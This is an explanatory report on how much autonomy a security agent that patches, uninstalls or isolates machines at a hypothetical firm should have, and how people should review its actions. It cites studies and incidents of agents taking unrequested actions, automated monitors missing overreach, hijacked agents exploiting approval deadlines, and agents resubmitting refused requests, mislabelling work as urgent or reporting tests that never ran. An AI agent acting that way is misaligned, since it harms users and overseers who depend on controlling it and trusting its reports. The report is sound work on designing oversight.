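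People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 40 percent of the unrequested ones. They allowed 88 percent of the calls to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 percent of the public posts about the user's trip. Some may have noticed that nobody had asked for the call but allowed it because they thought it was a good idea.

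Security teams have dealt with a related problem for decades, because their monitoring tools raise many more alarms than there are attacks. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023), 51 people each judged 50 simulated alarms. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86 percent were false for the other. The second group's precision, the share of alarms they judged real that were real, was 47 percent lower, and they took 40 percent longer. The groups did not differ significantly in how many real attacks they recognised.

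Lower precision doesn't necessarily mean worse judgement. If participants in both groups recognise 80 percent of real attacks and mistake 20 percent of false alarms for attacks, precision is 80 percent in the first group but 39 percent in the second, because the second group saw only seven real attacks and 43 false alarms. The median participant in *Cry Wolf* (2020) finished in about 16 minutes, so the experiment doesn't measure performance over a long shift.

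The same arithmetic applies to a person who reviews an agent's work. If 3 percent of 2,000 requests are wrong, a reviewer who catches half of the errors and rejects 5 percent of the correct requests will be right in 30 rejections and mistaken in 97. A reviewer who learns that about three quarters of their rejections were mistaken may start to reject fewer requests.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

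Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93 percent of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to its August 2026 figures. These rates alone don't show whether users reviewed the requests carefully. If 97 percent of requests are right, a perfect reviewer approves 97 percent, but so does a reviewer who rejects 3 percent at random and catches only 3 percent of the mistakes.

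A reviewer that approves most requests can still be good at catching mistakes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer from OpenAI that approved 99.1 percent of real requests but refused 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

Larkfield would have to plant known mistakes to find out which kind of reviewer it has. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes testing security teams in a similar way, by injecting artificial attacks and measuring how many the analysts identify. Larkfield could mix in requests that contain deliberate errors but would have no effect if approved. If the reviewer caught 20 of 40 such requests, the true catch rate would probably be between 34 and 66 percent.

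*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about an agent's permission requests. Of these, 34 percent said they had grown less careful over time, about 48 percent said they read requests carefully, and 21 percent said they approved by default. However, 77 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

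Experienced users also seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Watching and stepping in can work for code with saved earlier versions, but not for a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS.

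### Two thousand requests

If each of Larkfield's 400 laptops has five findings and the agent asks about each finding separately, the reviewer gets 2,000 requests. At one minute each, reviewing them takes more than 33 hours, which is most of a working week.

If the same five programs cause the findings on every laptop, the agent can ask five questions instead. The reviewer could spend half an hour on each and finish in two and a half hours, with time to ask the finance department about the archiving tool.

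When one request covers 400 laptops, one wrong approval affects all of them. Separate requests give the reviewer 400 chances to notice that the agent has misunderstood something. If those chances were independent, a reviewer who noticed the mistake only 5 percent of the time would catch it after about 20 laptops on average and could stop the rest. The chances aren't fully independent, because every request contains the same information, but a grouped request gives the reviewer only one chance. Larkfield should therefore install a group's changes in stages, even after approving them together.

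Grouping laptops into one request can also hide exceptions, because the same command can have different effects on different laptops. If the agent has found recent use of the tool on a laptop, or a script that mentions it, that laptop should go in a separate request.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version of grouping for code changes. Meta vets a fixed program once if it makes the same mechanical change in many places, but checks each change separately when a language model writes them, because the model may write something different each time. By the same logic, a group approval at Larkfield should cover one fixed script that the reviewer can read, rather than let the agent improvise on each laptop.

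### Better requests

Hossain and colleagues tested how the content of a request affects the decision. They divided 80 volunteers among four designs, and each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
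| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from organising them may be due to chance, because the plausible range runs from 20 points better to 4 points worse. At 33 seconds each, reviewing 2,000 requests would still take 18 hours, so well-prepared requests are practical for Larkfield only if there are few of them. Reviewers may also be less alert in real work, where far fewer than half of the requests are bad.

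Three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors in long lists of an agent's steps. A new display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong, so improving the display can also mislead reviewers.

A useful request to remove the archiving tool would include:

- the exact program, version and laptops, taken from system records instead of the agent's description
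- the people, scripts and services that use the tool, and where the agent looked for them
- how to restore the tool, and whether anyone has tested this
- the risk of leaving the flaw open, and when the request expires

Knowing where the agent searched helps the reviewer, because an agent that missed the payroll script will also leave it off the list of affected services. If the request shows that the agent didn't search shared drives, the reviewer can ask someone to check them. Hossain and colleagues' system likewise marks missing evidence as unknown instead of treating the action as safe.

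*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also recommends dry runs, which show what an action would change without carrying it out. A dry run of the uninstaller would list the tool's files but not the payroll job, which the log-only trial described earlier would reveal. A rollback plan only limits the damage from a missed mistake. None of the experiments here measured how dry runs or rollback plans affect reviewers' decisions.

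When the agent asks for approval also matters. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of its plans, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but they do seem to read the plans. The 48 participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) preferred confirming steps during a task to confirming only at the end, which would be too late to prevent an uninstall.

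Fewer requests don't always lead to better decisions. Yan had another 35 participants write four standing rules before the day began. This cut requests from 18 to about 11, but these participants blocked 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than those asked to approve every action. They chose "ask me" for 81 percent of the rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The reason is unclear, and Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment ended.

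### Automated checks and second reviewers

An automated reviewer can handle most requests before a person sees them. Trębacz and colleagues give an example of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those, so only three reached the user.

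Meta's system has reviewed more than 535,000 code changes. The changes it reviews are reverted a third as often as others and cause production incidents a fiftieth as often. But the system selects low-risk changes to review, so these figures don't show that it reviews better than people do.

Anthropic's automated check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which its agent had gone too far, and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic says the check can't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

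An automated reviewer's decisions can depend on what it is given to read. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), giving AI reviewers a detailed account of how another AI had done its work reduced the share of flawed work they missed from 1.4 percent to zero, but raised false alarms on good work from 39 to 60 percent. Anthropic's check sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

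These checks screen mainly for destructive or unauthorised actions. They would probably allow the agent to uninstall the archiving tool from the payroll laptop, because an administrator had asked for its removal. Larkfield also needs a more specific check, such as a program that searches the laptop's scheduled tasks for the tool's name.

Sending the right requests to a person isn't enough either. In a third group of Yan's participants, an AI model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven unrequested ones. The participants approved those seven 46 percent of the time. The requests only described the action, and a warning that explained the model's concern might have helped.

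For rare, severe actions, Larkfield could require two reviewers. If each independently catches half of the errors, together they miss a quarter. But two people reading the same request are likely to miss the same things. Anthropic's test gives a rough measure of this overlap between a person and an automated check. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands the check missed (5 percent), compared with 13.6 percent of all the commands. For the payroll laptop, a second reviewer from finance would probably help more than a second administrator would. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend agreement among several agents for actions with moderate stakes, plus a person's approval when the stakes are high. None of the experiments here tested a second human reviewer.

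### When nobody answers

A request may go unanswered because the reviewer is asleep, on holiday or overwhelmed. Codex treats an automated review that times out as a refusal, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026). Refusing a coding agent's request usually only delays the work, but refusing a security agent's request leaves the flaw open. With the figures used earlier, three days without an answer add an expected loss of $90 on one laptop but $15,000 on the web server.

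The agent could instead go ahead if nobody objects before a deadline. This gives people a veto, but it isn't approval, because the agent may act before anyone has read the request. The countdown should start only when a named person has opened the request. Otherwise, an attacker who hijacks the agent could have it ask at 2 a.m. on a public holiday and wait for the deadline to pass. The log should record the outcome as "no objection" rather than "approved".

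If the reviewer doesn't answer a request to patch the web server, it is better to ask someone else. The system could try a second person after 15 minutes and a third after 30. If nobody has replied within an hour, the agent could apply a temporary traffic filter that Larkfield had approved in advance, and keep asking about the patch. An unanswered request to remove the archiving tool can expire and go to the reviewer again the next working day.

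A reviewer's answer needs limits too. When a Codex user overrides a refusal by the automated reviewer, the approval covers only that exact action and one retry, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. A person's refusal should also last, because an agent that can keep resubmitting a request will probably get it approved. If a reviewer has a 40 percent chance of approving a bad request each time, five attempts have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one approval. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people reject either one action or the whole approach. Larkfield's reviewer could then tell the agent either to leave the archiving tool alone tonight or never to remove it from the payroll laptop.

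## Which actions should an agent take without asking?

A security agent can reasonably act without asking when a person has already approved the procedure and someone can easily undo the result. Larkfield's agent could update most of the laptops under those conditions. It should ask before it uninstalls anything, and it should only advise on the version of the payroll database.

### Five degrees of autonomy

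An agent can have more or less freedom to act:

- Advise only: the agent recommends an action and a person carries it out.
- Per-action approval: the agent carries out one particular action after a person agrees to it.
- Act unless vetoed: the agent announces an action and goes ahead if nobody objects in time.
- Standing approval: a person agrees in advance to a class of actions under stated conditions, such as updating the archiving tool on any laptop except the payroll one, four at a time.
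- Act and report: the agent chooses any action its access rights allow and tells people afterwards.

All of these except standing approval appear in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. Their ten-level scale is based on one that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978 for undersea robots. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, and at level 5 it carries out the action if a person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it ignores people altogether.

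Parasuraman and colleagues also treated gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out as separate functions, because a system can have a different level of automation for each. Larkfield's agent could search every laptop for scripts that use the archiving tool and report afterwards, since reading a script changes nothing. It could still need approval to run the uninstaller.

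ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, calls a change with standing approval a "standard change". Metro State University's guide, *Change Enablement*, describes standard changes as low-risk, routine and based on an established, documented procedure. ServiceNow's *Change types* (2024) adds that the steps must be repeatable and have a proven record. An agent that writes new commands for each laptop doesn't meet these conditions, even if it does the same job each time.

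Urgent patches fit this system badly. In Virginia Tech's *Operational Change Management*, a change that must happen immediately to fix a vulnerability counts as an emergency change. BMC, which sells IT management software, says emergency changes need direct oversight and careful consideration. People therefore have the least time to review the patches that need the most attention. One way round this is to write, test and approve the emergency procedure in advance.

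The UK Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, has adopted a version of this idea. Its *Security Standard* (2026) allows automated tools four tiers of authority. They can notify someone (Inform), remind someone of a deadline (Remind), propose a mitigation that needs approval (Warn), or carry out a pre-approved containment or repair (Respond). An accountable person must make the decision when the risk exceeds the tool's authority or the tool's confidence is low. No tier lets a tool act because nobody objected, or take an action that wasn't pre-approved and report it later.

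### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say that the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, should decide when the agent needs approval. This is sensible because the same mistake can affect both the agent's action and its decision to ask. An agent that wrongly treats the archiving tool as unused will also treat removing it as too minor to mention.

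The agencies want operators to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood (presumably of harm) and reversibility. How an action is classified has to depend on the machine as well as the command, since uninstalling the archiving tool is minor on most of Larkfield's laptops but serious on the payroll laptop.

A person should approve any high-impact action beforehand. The agencies' examples include resetting a system, sending traffic out of the network and deleting critical records. They don't say whether restarting a server to finish a patch counts as a reset. If it does, most operating-system patches on servers need approval. They also don't say whether each action needs its own approval or one approval can cover a class of actions. A standing approval seems adequate for a rehearsed restart at 3 a.m., but one for deleting critical records would remove the protection that prior approval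 provides.

The agencies also want autonomy to grow in stages. An agent starts with limited access, perhaps only to a test environment, and operators expand or reduce its freedom as they continue to evaluate it. When the agent is uncertain, it should stop and ask a person. That default works well when the agent is about to delete something, but stopping during an attack can let the attacker continue. Larkfield therefore also needs to specify a safe action for the agent to take before it stops.

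### Cautious about agents, quick with updates

The same guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's NCSC, one of the agencies behind the guidance, gave his warning about urgent updates the same day.

For ordinary updates, the two messages don't conflict. An update service that follows fixed rules can install patches by default without AI, so Larkfield doesn't need an agent to update its browsers. The agencies also suggest considering simpler alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks.

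An agent could save the most time on machines that automatic updating can't handle, because each one needs investigation, but its mistakes there would also do the most harm. The payroll database holds sensitive data and the web server is critical to the business, so taken literally, the agencies' advice would rule out using the agent on either. But the agencies also describe how people should approve an agent's high-stakes actions, and such approval would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work.

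They say an agent must not be able to progress to riskier activities by itself, so they may intend that it needs approval to go beyond low-risk work. On that reading, Larkfield's agent could find out which programs connect to the database, prepare a firewall rule and test it on a copy. A person would then decide whether to apply the rule. The agent would need to read the database's version and connection settings, but not anyone's salary.

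### Three competing positions

The case for broad autonomy rests on speed. Cogent, which sells AI software for managing vulnerabilities, sets out six levels in *Autonomy, built for real environments*, from manual work at level 0 to level 5, at which software repairs all systems, including live ones, without approval. Cogent has a commercial interest in customers delegating more work. The Department for Work and Pensions has no such product to sell, and it also wants automated containment because attackers now operate "at machine speed", but it requires the automation to stay within set policies. Its position supports fast responses, but not letting an AI system choose any repair.

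Waiting for approval can be expensive. In the earlier example, a two-day wait added $10,000 to Larkfield's expected losses on the web server alone. But it's unclear whether the agent is reliable enough to act without approval, because the published tests don't include an error rate for agents that patch or uninstall software on live machines.

Others want a person to approve every change to a live system, or at least every risky one. Arifin and colleagues' AgenticVM works this way. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that AI-written patches need oversight from engineers who know the code. Their employer, 1Password, sells security software and benefits from the publicity, but has no obvious interest in slower patching. Wheeler, who writes for a foundation rather than a vendor, also warns against assuming that AI can correctly fix every vulnerability. Both warnings are about source code, so they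 apply only indirectly to an agent that installs a software maker's finished update.

Although Cogent's goal is full autonomy, it currently recommends only level 2 or 3 for live systems that customers use, and level 3 for internal ones. At both levels, people apply the fix themselves. But requiring approval for everything would give Larkfield's reviewer up to 2,000 requests, and tired reviewers miss mistakes.

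Czarniak, of Google's consultancy Mandiant, takes the third position, at least for containing attacks. Under this arrangement, AI recommends a response and a fixed, pre-tested procedure carries it out. Google sells AI and security services, so it has something to gain from it. Red Hat, which sells automation software, takes a similar view.

At present, the strongest case is for using fixed procedures to change live machines, because staff can rehearse them and they run as fast as an agent would. If a procedure checks for exceptions such as the payroll script and sends them to a person, its inflexibility mostly causes delays. A procedure can still be wrong, as CrowdStrike's was, so it also needs a staged rollout.

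### What products do by default

Microsoft's remediation agent only advises. It needs only read permissions and doesn't cover computers that run Windows Server, according to Microsoft's *Vulnerability Remediation Agent*. Larkfield could use it for the laptops but not for its two servers. Nobody can pause or stop a run once it has started. This matters little because the agent only reads, though it would be alarming if the agent changed machines.

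In its limited preview, the agent ran by default under the account of the administrator who set it up, so it had more access than it needed if that account had wider rights. A dedicated read-only account avoids this.

Microsoft's marketing describes a more capable agent than its documentation does. According to the description of a Microsoft promotional video, customers can "schedule ongoing fixes". But according to Microsoft's manual as of April 2026, the agent didn't support scheduled runs, and administrators had to carry out the fixes themselves. The permissions a product needs are a better guide to what it can do than the word "remediation" in its name.

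Intune can require a second administrator to approve a script before it runs on Windows computers. Microsoft's *Change Review Agent* examines these requests and recommends whether to approve them, but an administrator still decides.

Other products go further. Qualys' agent can carry out the remedy it chooses, and Shirudo loads a shield once the operator has approved it. Claude Code now relies by default on an automated reviewer for many actions that a person used to approve. A buyer therefore can't tell from the word "agent" whether a product only gives advice or also acts, and should check what it does by default before connecting it to a live system.

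### A permission table for Larkfield

The table below applies when no attack is under way, the laptops have recent snapshots, and staff have tested the servers' backups by restoring them.

| | Laptops | Web server | Payroll database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Standing approval, four laptops first. The maker has tested the patch, and the agent can roll it back. | Per-action approval. A fault could stop orders, and the test copy may not reveal it. | Advise only. The supplier supports one version, and an upgrade may be impossible to undo. |
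| Uninstall | One approval per program, after a trial block. A hidden script may need it. | Per-action approval. Another part of the site may use the component. | Advise only. Larkfield couldn't pay anyone. |
| Disable | Standing approval if a 30-day log shows no use. An administrator can lift the block in a minute. | Standing approval for a tested list of optional features. Customers don't need them to order. | Per-action approval from finance. The feature may be needed only at year end. |
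| Isolate | Standing approval for up to four laptops that show signs of a break-in. Few people lose work. | Per-action approval. Customers can't order while the site is offline. | Standing approval for a tested rule that admits only the payroll application. Payroll keeps running. |

The payroll laptop is an exception to the first column. An administrator and someone in finance must both approve each change to it, because its failure would have much the same effect as a database failure. Like Larkfield's other rules, this exception has to be enforced outside the agent.

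A separate program must be able to check the conditions, such as whether a snapshot is less than a day old, a patch is on the approved list, or the log shows no use. It can't check whether an action is "low-risk", so with that condition the agent ends up deciding for itself when to ask.

The table restricts uninstalling more than the earlier arithmetic for a single laptop did, because the same mistake could affect hundreds of laptops. But waiting two days for approval would cost $60 per laptop in exposure, or about $22,000 for the 369 laptops without a known user or script. If the agent first blocks the archiving tool on those laptops, most of the exposure ends, and Larkfield can take its time over the permanent removal at little cost.

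Once a reviewer has approved the removal, the agent could give each laptop's user a week's notice and let them keep the tool by objecting. This veto is useful because some users may know about a yearly job that needs the tool but doesn't appear in any log.

The database's entry can also change. The Department for Work and Pensions normally reviews a decision to tolerate a vulnerability every three months, but cancels it immediately if attackers begin exploiting the flaw. Under a similar rule, Larkfield's decision to leave the database unpatched would lapse at that point, and somebody would have to decide again.

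### An attack when nobody answers

Suppose attackers start exploiting the web server's flaw at 2 a.m. on a Saturday and nobody on call answers. The Department for Work and Pensions has a "mitigate-first" rule for emergencies like this. In its more modern systems, staff or automated tools must block the route of a critical attack within 12 hours and remove the vulnerability within five days of a patch becoming available. Its vulnerability teams can block an attack based on reliable intelligence alone, before a tested patch exists.

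An example shows why a reversible mitigation should usually come first. Suppose the attack has a 1 percent chance per hour of succeeding and a break-in would cost $500,000, so each hour of exposure costs an expected $5,000. As before, the patch has a 2 percent chance of causing a $200,000 failure, and a reviewer catches half of such mistakes, so approval prevents $2,000 of expected harm. Without a mitigation, waiting for the reviewer's answer is worthwhile for only about 24 minutes.

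A traffic filter that stops 90 percent of the attacks cuts the cost of exposure to $500 an hour, which makes it worth waiting about four hours. Larkfield could therefore give the agent standing approval to apply a tested filter immediately, and to install the patch if nobody has answered by 6 a.m. Before installing the patch, the agent would need to confirm that it has passed on the test copy and that a new backup exists. The agent should also save the server's memory before any restart, in case the attackers have already got in.

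The next option is to take the site offline. If that costs $2,000 an hour in lost orders, using the filter alone is cheaper at the assumed rate of attack. Once the chance of a break-in without the filter rises above 4 percent an hour, the expected loss with the filter in place exceeds the lost orders, and the agent should disconnect the server. Evidence that an intruder already has control would also justify disconnecting it. The server should stay on, with one protected connection through which the agent or an administrator can reconnect it.

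Some containment measures are hard to reverse. The department's list of automated responses includes "isolating or terminating" an affected machine. Terminating a rented cloud machine can delete its disk, along with unsaved orders and evidence of the attack, so an agent acting without approval should isolate the machine instead.

The department also requires automatic rollback if a change badly degrades a service. During an attack, this rule could remove a filter because it slows the website, which would let the attackers back in. Larkfield would do better to switch to a simpler filter or take the site offline. The department also allows staff to skip staged delivery for emergency patches. That saves time, but a ten-minute trial on a few machines would add little delay and could catch a serious fault.

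Attackers can also exploit an agent's emergency powers. Someone who wants Larkfield's website offline could imitate an attack so that the agent disconnects it. The agent should need confirmation from a monitoring system it doesn't control before it disconnects anything, and should have permission to disconnect only one server. A temporary filter should have a review date, but if nobody responds on that date, the system should keep the filter and alert someone more senior.

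Patching immediately is sometimes better than mitigating first. For example, a browser update on a laptop is often as easy to reverse as a block, and it removes the flaw. The agent can install it right away, starting with a few laptops.

### Hospitals and industrial control

In hospitals and factories, a restart can injure someone. In April 2010 a faulty update led McAfee's antivirus software to treat a Windows system file as malicious and remove it, and many computers restarted repeatedly. Hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective operations and stopped treating emergency patients who had no traumatic injuries. Nobody had approved removing that particular file, but the software had, in effect, standing approval to remove anything it classed as malicious.

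A rule that an agent must never touch hospital computers would be too simple, because leaving machines unpatched can also harm patients. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Britain's National Audit Office estimated that England's health service had to cancel more than 19,000 appointments because of the attack.

The distinction between office computers and dangerous equipment can also mislead, because a change to an office computer can affect the equipment. In March 2008 an engineer updated a computer on the business network of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. When the computer restarted, it reset data on the control system. The missing data registered as a fall in cooling water, so the plant's safety systems shut the reactor down for 48 hours. The safety systems worked, but the engineer hadn't expected the update to affect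 them.

Even inspecting a system can disrupt it. The American standards institute NIST describes how a simple scan of an industrial network made a nine-foot robotic arm swing round. The Department for Work and Pensions bans logged-in scans of web applications on live services because they might disrupt those services. An agent in a factory should therefore get its inventory from existing records or by passively listening to network traffic, unless the equipment's maker has approved a scan.

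For equipment that treats patients or controls machinery, the agent should only advise, and it shouldn't have administrator rights. The person who approves a restart has to know what the equipment is doing, and an IT administrator may not. A nurse can see whether a patient is connected to a pump, and a plant operator knows whether a furnace can safely stop.

Isolation and shutdown need the same care. Switching off a saw is usually safe, but a ventilator or a cooling pump may not be safe to switch off. If an agent disconnects a bedside monitor from the network, the monitor may keep working but stop sending alarms to the nurses' station. It is better to give the agent standing approval to apply a tested rule at the edge of the equipment's network that blocks outside traffic but leaves the connections between devices and staff alone.

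Hospitals and many plants have people on duty all night, so they have less reason than Larkfield to let an agent act when nobody answers. They need a named person on each shift who can approve or refuse an emergency change.

### Widening and withdrawing permission

IT departments already have a way to extend standing approvals. EGI (2022), a European federation that provides computing for researchers, requires a change to go through normal approval before joining its list of standard changes. Larkfield could do the same with each procedure. The agent would first recommend updates to the archiving tool, then install them after approval, and later under standing approval. Success with that tool wouldn't entitle the agent to uninstall programs or patch servers.

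Establishing that the agent's updates are reliable takes longer than the number of installations suggests. If the agent updates five programs once a month on all 400 laptops, it performs 24,000 installations a year. But a faulty update tends to fail on many laptops for the same reason, so it is safer to count these as 60 updates. A year without a fault would show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 5 percent of updates are faulty. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about five years without a fault. Larkfield can't wait that long, so it should widen the agent's permission mainly where staged rollouts and snapshots limit the harm a faulty update can do.

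The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend reducing an agent's autonomy after failures and automatically restricting its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Withdrawing permission after a single fault would be too strict. If 3 percent of updates are faulty, the chance of at least one fault in 60 updates is 84 percent, so the agent would probably lose its permission within a year despite performing as expected. The chance of five or more faults in 60 updates is only about 3 percent, so five is a reasonable trigger for a review.

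The agent should immediately lose its permission to act without approval for some failures, even if they do no damage, such as changing a machine outside the approved list, repeating an action that a reviewer refused, or reporting a test that never ran. Larkfield should also watch for signs of poor change management that Metro State lists, such as frequent rollbacks and a high share of emergency changes. If emergencies have looser rules, a growing share of emergency changes may mean that the agent is labeling ordinary work as urgent.

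A record also stops being reliable when the agent changes. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, Larkfield should withdraw standing approval until it has repeated its tests with hidden payroll jobs on copied laptops. The same applies if Larkfield gives the agent new tools or moves payroll to another system. Meanwhile, the ordinary update service can keep installing routine patches so that the laptops aren't left exposed.

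## Whose permission does an agent need, and who answers for the damage?

A security agent needs permission from whoever has the right to decide what happens to the machine. A working password doesn't prove that the agent's operator has that right. If the agent does damage, the organisation running it will usually be liable to the people harmed, and may then try to recover what it paid from the agent's maker. No court seems to have ruled on a security agent's mistake yet, so this expectation about liability is based on cases about other software.

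Larkfield's agent can reach several devices that Larkfield doesn't own. Employees who read company email on their own phones have to install management software that can erase the phone. The courier company keeps a parcel scanner in Larkfield's warehouse. A customer once gave Larkfield a login to its server so staff could connect the two companies' ordering systems, and nobody cancelled the login. The agent may be able to change all of these devices, but Larkfield has no general right to delete an employee's apps, update the scanner or restart the customer's server.

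Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes a similar distinction. It requires anyone who changes a computer to be responsible for it and entitled to decide on that change, or to have consent from someone who is. Consent to one change doesn't cover every other change. An employee who lets Larkfield remove company email from a lost phone hasn't agreed to let it delete family photos.

Larkfield's inventory should therefore record who owns each device, who can consent to changes, and which changes they have agreed to. The software that issues the agent's credentials should deny access to a device if any of these entries is blank. Larkfield can still protect itself, because it controls its own network and data. Unless its contract with the courier forbids it, Larkfield can disconnect a vulnerable scanner and tell the courier. It can also stop sending company email to a phone until the phone's owner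 installs an update.

### Software changed or removed without asking

In August 2003 somebody released Welchia, a worm, or program that spreads between computers by itself. It broke into Windows machines through a flaw that another worm, Blaster, was already exploiting. It then deleted Blaster, installed Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. Its author may have meant to help, but Welchia's search for more machines flooded networks with traffic and disrupted Air Canada's check-in and a US Navy network. The owners had no say in when their machines restarted or how much traffic their networks carried.

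Apple had a much better case when it removed part of the video-calling program Zoom from Macs in July 2019. The security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh had reported that Zoom installed a hidden web server, which a malicious website could use to put a visitor into a video call with the camera on. The server stayed on the Mac after the user deleted Zoom, and could reinstall the program without the user's permission. Zoom at first defended the server as a way to save users a click, then released an update that removed it. A day later, Apple deleted the server through a silent update.

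People who had already deleted Zoom wouldn't have received Zoom's update, and most didn't know the server was there. Zoom said it had worked with Apple to test the removal, and its calls continued to work. The objection is that Apple deleted another company's software from other people's computers without asking them, and could use the same power to remove a program that people wanted. This removal is easier to defend because it was narrow and took away very little.

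Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, went much further in September 2024. The US government had banned it from selling its products in the United States and from updating them after 29 September. Kaspersky told customers by email that another company's product, UltraAV, would take over their protection. Many then found that Kaspersky's software had removed itself and installed UltraAV, and some also found a new VPN program. They objected that they had never chosen UltraAV and that the emails hadn't made it clear the switch would be automatic.

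Kaspersky replied that the switch prevented a gap in protection, but Windows normally turns on its own antivirus program when no other is running. Kaspersky could have offered UltraAV and let customers decide. Their agreement to receive Kaspersky's updates was poor evidence that they wanted software from a different company.

The FBI has used court warrants instead of owners' consent to remove malicious software from computers. In April 2021 it removed web shells, small programs that let intruders control a server remotely, from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers in the United States. It copied each shell as evidence, then deleted it by sending a command through the shell. The FBI didn't patch the servers or look for other malicious software, so intruders could break into unpatched servers again through the same flaw. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced a similar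 operation against PlugX, a spying program, on about 4,250 computers. The FBI used PlugX's own self-delete command, after testing that this didn't affect the computer's normal functions.

In both operations the government ran commands on computers whose owners weren't suspected of wrongdoing, and told them only afterwards. An owner who knew of a reason not to touch the machine couldn't say so in time. The FBI defended the Exchange operation on the grounds that weeks of public warnings had failed to get the remaining shells removed, and that a judge had approved a narrow operation. Larkfield has no such warrant, so it couldn't use the FBI's example to justify cleaning the courier's scanner.

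### Automatic updates under EU law

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets rules for makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. It doesn't give Larkfield, as a user, a right to update anyone else's machine. Danish Standards, Denmark's standards organisation, reproduces the Act's requirement on automatic security updates. Where these are applicable, the maker must switch them on by default and install them within an appropriate time. The maker must also tell users that an update is available, let them postpone it temporarily, and give them a "clear and easy-to-use opt-out mechanism".

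The Act's introductory text adds that makers should let users approve the download and installation as a final step. It also says the rule on automatic updates doesn't cover products mainly intended as components of other products, or products whose users wouldn't reasonably expect automatic updates. The second group includes products intended for professional networks, especially in critical and industrial settings where an update could interfere with operations. Makers of exempt products must still tell users about vulnerabilities and supply security updates without delay.

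The archiving tool would probably have to update itself by default if its maker sold it mainly to consumers, but the payroll database probably wouldn't, because it is a professional product. Neither rule would stop Larkfield from choosing a different update policy for its own machines.

Makers should also supply security updates separately from new features where technically feasible, so that users can get a fix without accepting a redesigned program. A replacement like UltraAV would be hard to describe as a security update to the original product.

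These requirements apply from 11 December 2027, a date the EU's 2026 amendments to its AI law didn't change. Products already on the market by then are exempt unless their makers substantially modify them. But since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must also report severe security incidents, and the Act's introductory text gives the example of an attacker who puts malicious code into the channel that delivers security updates.

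A security agent sold as a program is probably covered by these rules too. An agent that runs purely as an online service may not be, because the Act covers remote processing only when it is part of a product and the product needs it to perform one of its functions.

### When the AI Act would require human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and most security agents probably won't be. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, high-risk systems must be designed to allow this oversight. Overseers must be able to recognise their own tendency to rely too much on the system, reverse its output, and stop it "in a safe state", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. None of this requires a person to approve each action, so a standing approval could comply if someone can monitor the agent and intervene.

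Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for reducing over-reliance unevenly between an AI system's maker and the organisation using it. The maker must enable awareness of the problem. Awareness alone may not help much, since people in the approval experiments made better decisions when they received more facts about the action.

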